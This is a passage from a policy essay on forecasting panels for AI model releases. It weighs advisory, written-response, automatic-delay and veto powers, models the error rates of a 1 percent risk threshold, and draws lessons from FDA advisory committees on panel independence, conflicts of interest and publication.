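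Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audited risk reports but asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

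Congress hasn't passed any such law. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bill called FRONTIER that would combine independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House.

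### Four degrees of force

A company or a legislator could give a panel's forecast one of four levels of authority. The forecast could be advice, or the company could have to respond to it in writing. A forecast above some threshold could automatically trigger a review or delay, or the panel could have a veto over the release.

If forecasts are only advisory, the decision stays with someone who is responsible for it and can weigh things the panel wasn't asked about, such as the model's benefits. Panellists also have less reason to skew their forecasts if no single number determines the decision. But a company under commercial pressure can ignore advice or avoid asking for it. OpenAI published a prediction that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce racing, but released the model without that delay and didn't explain why. Companies do sometimes accept costly delays voluntarily.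 Amodei says that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Outsiders who hear about announced delays still can't see which warnings companies decide to ignore.

With little extra work, a duty to answer in writing would have made OpenAI state whether it doubted the GPT-4 forecast or accepted it and thought the benefits of launching were greater. The weakness of such a duty is that lawyers can write an empty answer, so a company could claim to have carefully considered every forecast and still launch every time. One remedy is to require the decision-maker to give a probability too. If the panel in the tax-letter case puts the chance of a million-dollar scam at 10 percent and the launch manager puts it at 2 percent, the company can record both forecasts and, after a few dozen launches, compare how accurate the panel and the manager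 have been.

A written answer can't stop a reckless launch, and it makes the decision-maker more accountable only if someone reads it. The company should therefore send it to the board before the launch and publish it later, with dangerous details removed.

The advantage of an automatic review or delay is that the company commits to it before knowing which launch will be affected. Agreeing in January that a 1 percent risk of catastrophe requires a delay is much easier than accepting a delay in June, when a rival's launch is a week away. The company also can't quietly decide that a particular forecast doesn't count.

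The company can influence the question that the panel answers. If the panel forecasts scams that cost victims at least $1 million, the company can raise the minimum to $10 million and get a lower probability. It can also split a launch into small updates. Ten updates that each add a 0.9 percent risk would all pass a 1 percent threshold, but their combined risk would be 8.6 percent if the risks are independent. To prevent both, someone other than the launch team should write the questions, and the threshold should apply to the total risk over a year.

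The rule must also specify what happens if reviewers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could launch if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to test every major model in time. If developers instead had to wait for testing to finish, an understaffed agency could delay every launch, including launches of models that would help people.

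Of the four options, only a veto stops a chief executive who is determined to launch. The best argument for a veto is that an epidemic or a wave of fraud would mostly hurt people who had no say in the launch. But a forecasting panel should not hold it. Forecasters estimate the chance of harm, and a release decision also requires judging how much risk the benefits justify. Nobody elected forecasters to make that judgement, and their skill at estimating probabilities doesn't qualify them for it.

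A veto would also give companies a reason to try to capture the panel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and didn't approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. A large developer could likewise benefit from a panel that was strict with newcomers. A company could also press for panellists who never put the risk above 0.5 percent.

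A government agency that uses a panel's forecast as evidence should hold the veto rather than the panel itself, because the agency can hear from the company, weigh the benefits, and defend its decision in court. The US government has already blocked access to models, as in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. But LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that the legal powers available for this weren't designed for advanced AI and give the affected company no due process. A law with a defined procedure would be better for both developers and the public.

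### How often a 1 percent threshold would be wrong

Suppose a company must delay any launch that its panel gives more than a 1 percent chance of causing a specified catastrophe. How often this rule leads to mistakes depends on how accurate the panel is. Assume that the logarithm of the panel's estimate is normally distributed around the logarithm of the true risk, with a standard deviation of ln 3, so that about two thirds of estimates fall between a third of the true risk and three times it.

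If the true risk is r and the threshold is T, the probability of a delay is

P(delay) = Φ(ln(r/T) / ln 3)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a true risk of 0.3 percent and a threshold of 1 percent, this is Φ(−1.10), or about 14 percent. For a true risk of 3 percent it is Φ(1), or about 84 percent, so a launch that is three times as risky as the rule allows still escapes 16 percent of the time.

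Now suppose that of 100 launches, 90 have a true risk of 0.3 percent and ten have a true risk of 3 percent.

| Threshold | Chance that a 0.3 percent risk triggers a delay | Chance that a 3 percent risk escapes | Unnecessary delays in 100 launches | Dangerous launches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | 50 percent | 2 percent | 45 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 percent | 32 percent | 5 percent | 29 | 0.5 |
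| 1 percent | 14 percent | 16 percent | 12 | 1.6 |
| 2 percent | 4 percent | 36 percent | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 percent | 2 percent | 50 percent | 2 | 5 |

At the 1 percent threshold, the company delays about 21 launches, 12 of them unnecessarily. This would happen even with a fairly good panel, because safer launches are so much more common. A manager who sees that most delayed models were harmless may conclude that the panel is alarmist, although it caught more than eight of the ten dangerous launches.

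Lowering the threshold to 0.5 percent catches about one more dangerous launch but causes about 17 more unnecessary delays. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the harm. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 billion and a delay gives the company time to reduce a 3 percent risk to 0.3 percent. The lower threshold then prevents about $290 million in expected losses. That averages about $16 million for each extra delay, and delaying a leading model could easily cost more. For an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion, the break-even point is $1.6 billion per delay, and the lower threshold looks well worthwhile, so it makes little sense to use the same threshold for fraud and epidemics.

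A factor of three may also be optimistic. When Parry and colleagues asked about the risk of a large outbreak, the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. If those answers were spread log-normally around the truth, a single respondent would typically be off by a factor of about 50, and a 1 percent rule based on one person would make each kind of error nearly 40 percent of the time. Using the median of five independent respondents would still leave both error rates close to 30 percent. It would take about 20 respondents to reduce the typical error to a factor of three, and more if they shared the same mistaken assumptions.

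Bias is a separate problem. If a panel tends to report half the true risk, a 1 percent threshold works like a 2 percent one, and the forecasts for 36 percent of launches with a true risk of 3 percent fall below the threshold. The company can't correct for this without a record of outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare to provide one.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better estimates reduce both. If the company asked two independent panels of the same quality and took the geometric mean of their estimates, it would delay 6 percent of releases with a 0.3 percent risk instead of 14 percent, and miss 8 percent of those with a 3 percent risk instead of 16 percent. A second panel costs far less than an unnecessary delay, so when a forecast falls near the threshold, the company should get a second opinion first. This is a good reason to prefer an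 automatic review to an automatic delay.

### What drug regulators do with their advisers

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has consulted advisory committees of outside specialists, who discuss a drug or medical device in public and usually vote. The vote doesn't bind the agency, which makes its own decision.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings at which committees voted. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22 percent of cases, and in three quarters of these it was more restrictive than the committee. It departed more often when the committee was divided.

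*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found closer agreement for prescription drugs alone. The FDA approved 97 percent of new drugs after a favourable vote, but also a third of those that a committee had voted against. In the best-known case, it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 although no committee member had voted that the main trial evidence supported it. Three members resigned in protest at the approval.

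Advice can therefore be influential without being binding, at least when the vote is public and everyone can see if the agency overrules it. The figures don't show who was right when the FDA and its committees disagreed. They also leave out the cases in which the FDA didn't consult a committee, and not consulting one may be the most effective way to avoid unwelcome advice. Daval and colleagues found that the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

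The FDA doesn't earn money from the drugs it approves, and when it overrules its advisers, it is usually more cautious than they were. An AI company that overrules a release panel is judging its own product and would probably be less cautious than the panel. It would be more like a drug company that appointed the advisory committee, heard its advice in private and then approved its own drug.

The evidence is also much better in medicine. An FDA committee typically sees randomised trials of the actual drug in hundreds or thousands of patients, while a release panel has test results and a chain of estimates about what criminals might do. A release panel is therefore less reliable. But independent scrutiny matters more for an AI release, because the people at risk can't refuse it, whereas most of a drug's side effects fall on patients who chose to take it.

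The main practical objection to copying the FDA is that it would be too slow. Sacks compared an earlier version of Amodei's idea to a queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that the FDA takes years to approve new products. But trials take up most of the time needed to bring a drug to market, and a committee meeting usually lasts only a day or two. A standing panel that already knew the company's models could probably give its forecast within a week.

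### Who sits on the panel and what it can publish

The company's leadership shouldn't choose the panel alone. OpenAI's leadership chooses its advisory group this way, and a member who wants another one-year term has a reason not to challenge them too much. Anthropic has a better rule for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the reviewers since April 2026, and it can also request a review that the policy wouldn't otherwise require (Anthropic, 2026).

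Anthropic's policy also has fairly detailed rules on conflicts of interest. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company. The people who do the review, and their superiors, can't have one either, nor can they have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The rules don't cover a reviewer's donors. Sacks has alleged that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Open Philanthropy has partly funded METR, and that the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

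None of this shows that METR was lenient with Anthropic, and its October review suggests that it wasn't. But readers can't tell how much more critical a reviewer without these ties would have been. The field is small, so a strict ban on indirect ties might exclude most people who know enough to be useful. A panel could instead include some members from outside the field, such as fraud investigators or superforecasters with no connection to AI, and publish every member's interests.

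Direct payment from the company is also a problem. The same article reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's policy excludes teams whose revenue depends "entirely" on it and similar companies. A firm as large as Accenture would still qualify, but the partners who manage a contract worth $200 million a year would have a strong incentive to keep it. Several developers could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent body hire the panels, so that no panel depends on the company it is assessing.

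Panellists also need to see what the decision-makers see. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports get everything except what the company has to redact for legal reasons, and at least 200 employees can read the full version. Evaluators inside the companies should in principle see even more, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised. A panel that gets only a summary should say so next to its forecast, and the company could ask the panel how much the missing information might change that forecast.

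Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment, starting at about the time it submits the report to the board and the Trust, so a decision could come before the review is finished. Anthropic hopes to have reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. A release panel would need this requirement from the start, because a forecast that arrives after the launch can't influence the decision to launch.

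OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, but it doesn't promise to reveal whether it overruled its advisory group. Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their disagreements and their concerns about how the company treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. A release panel should have at least the same right. It should also publish individual forecasts under code names, because a median may not show that one forecaster disagreed. If that forecaster is a fraud investigator, her reasons may be the most useful part of the record.
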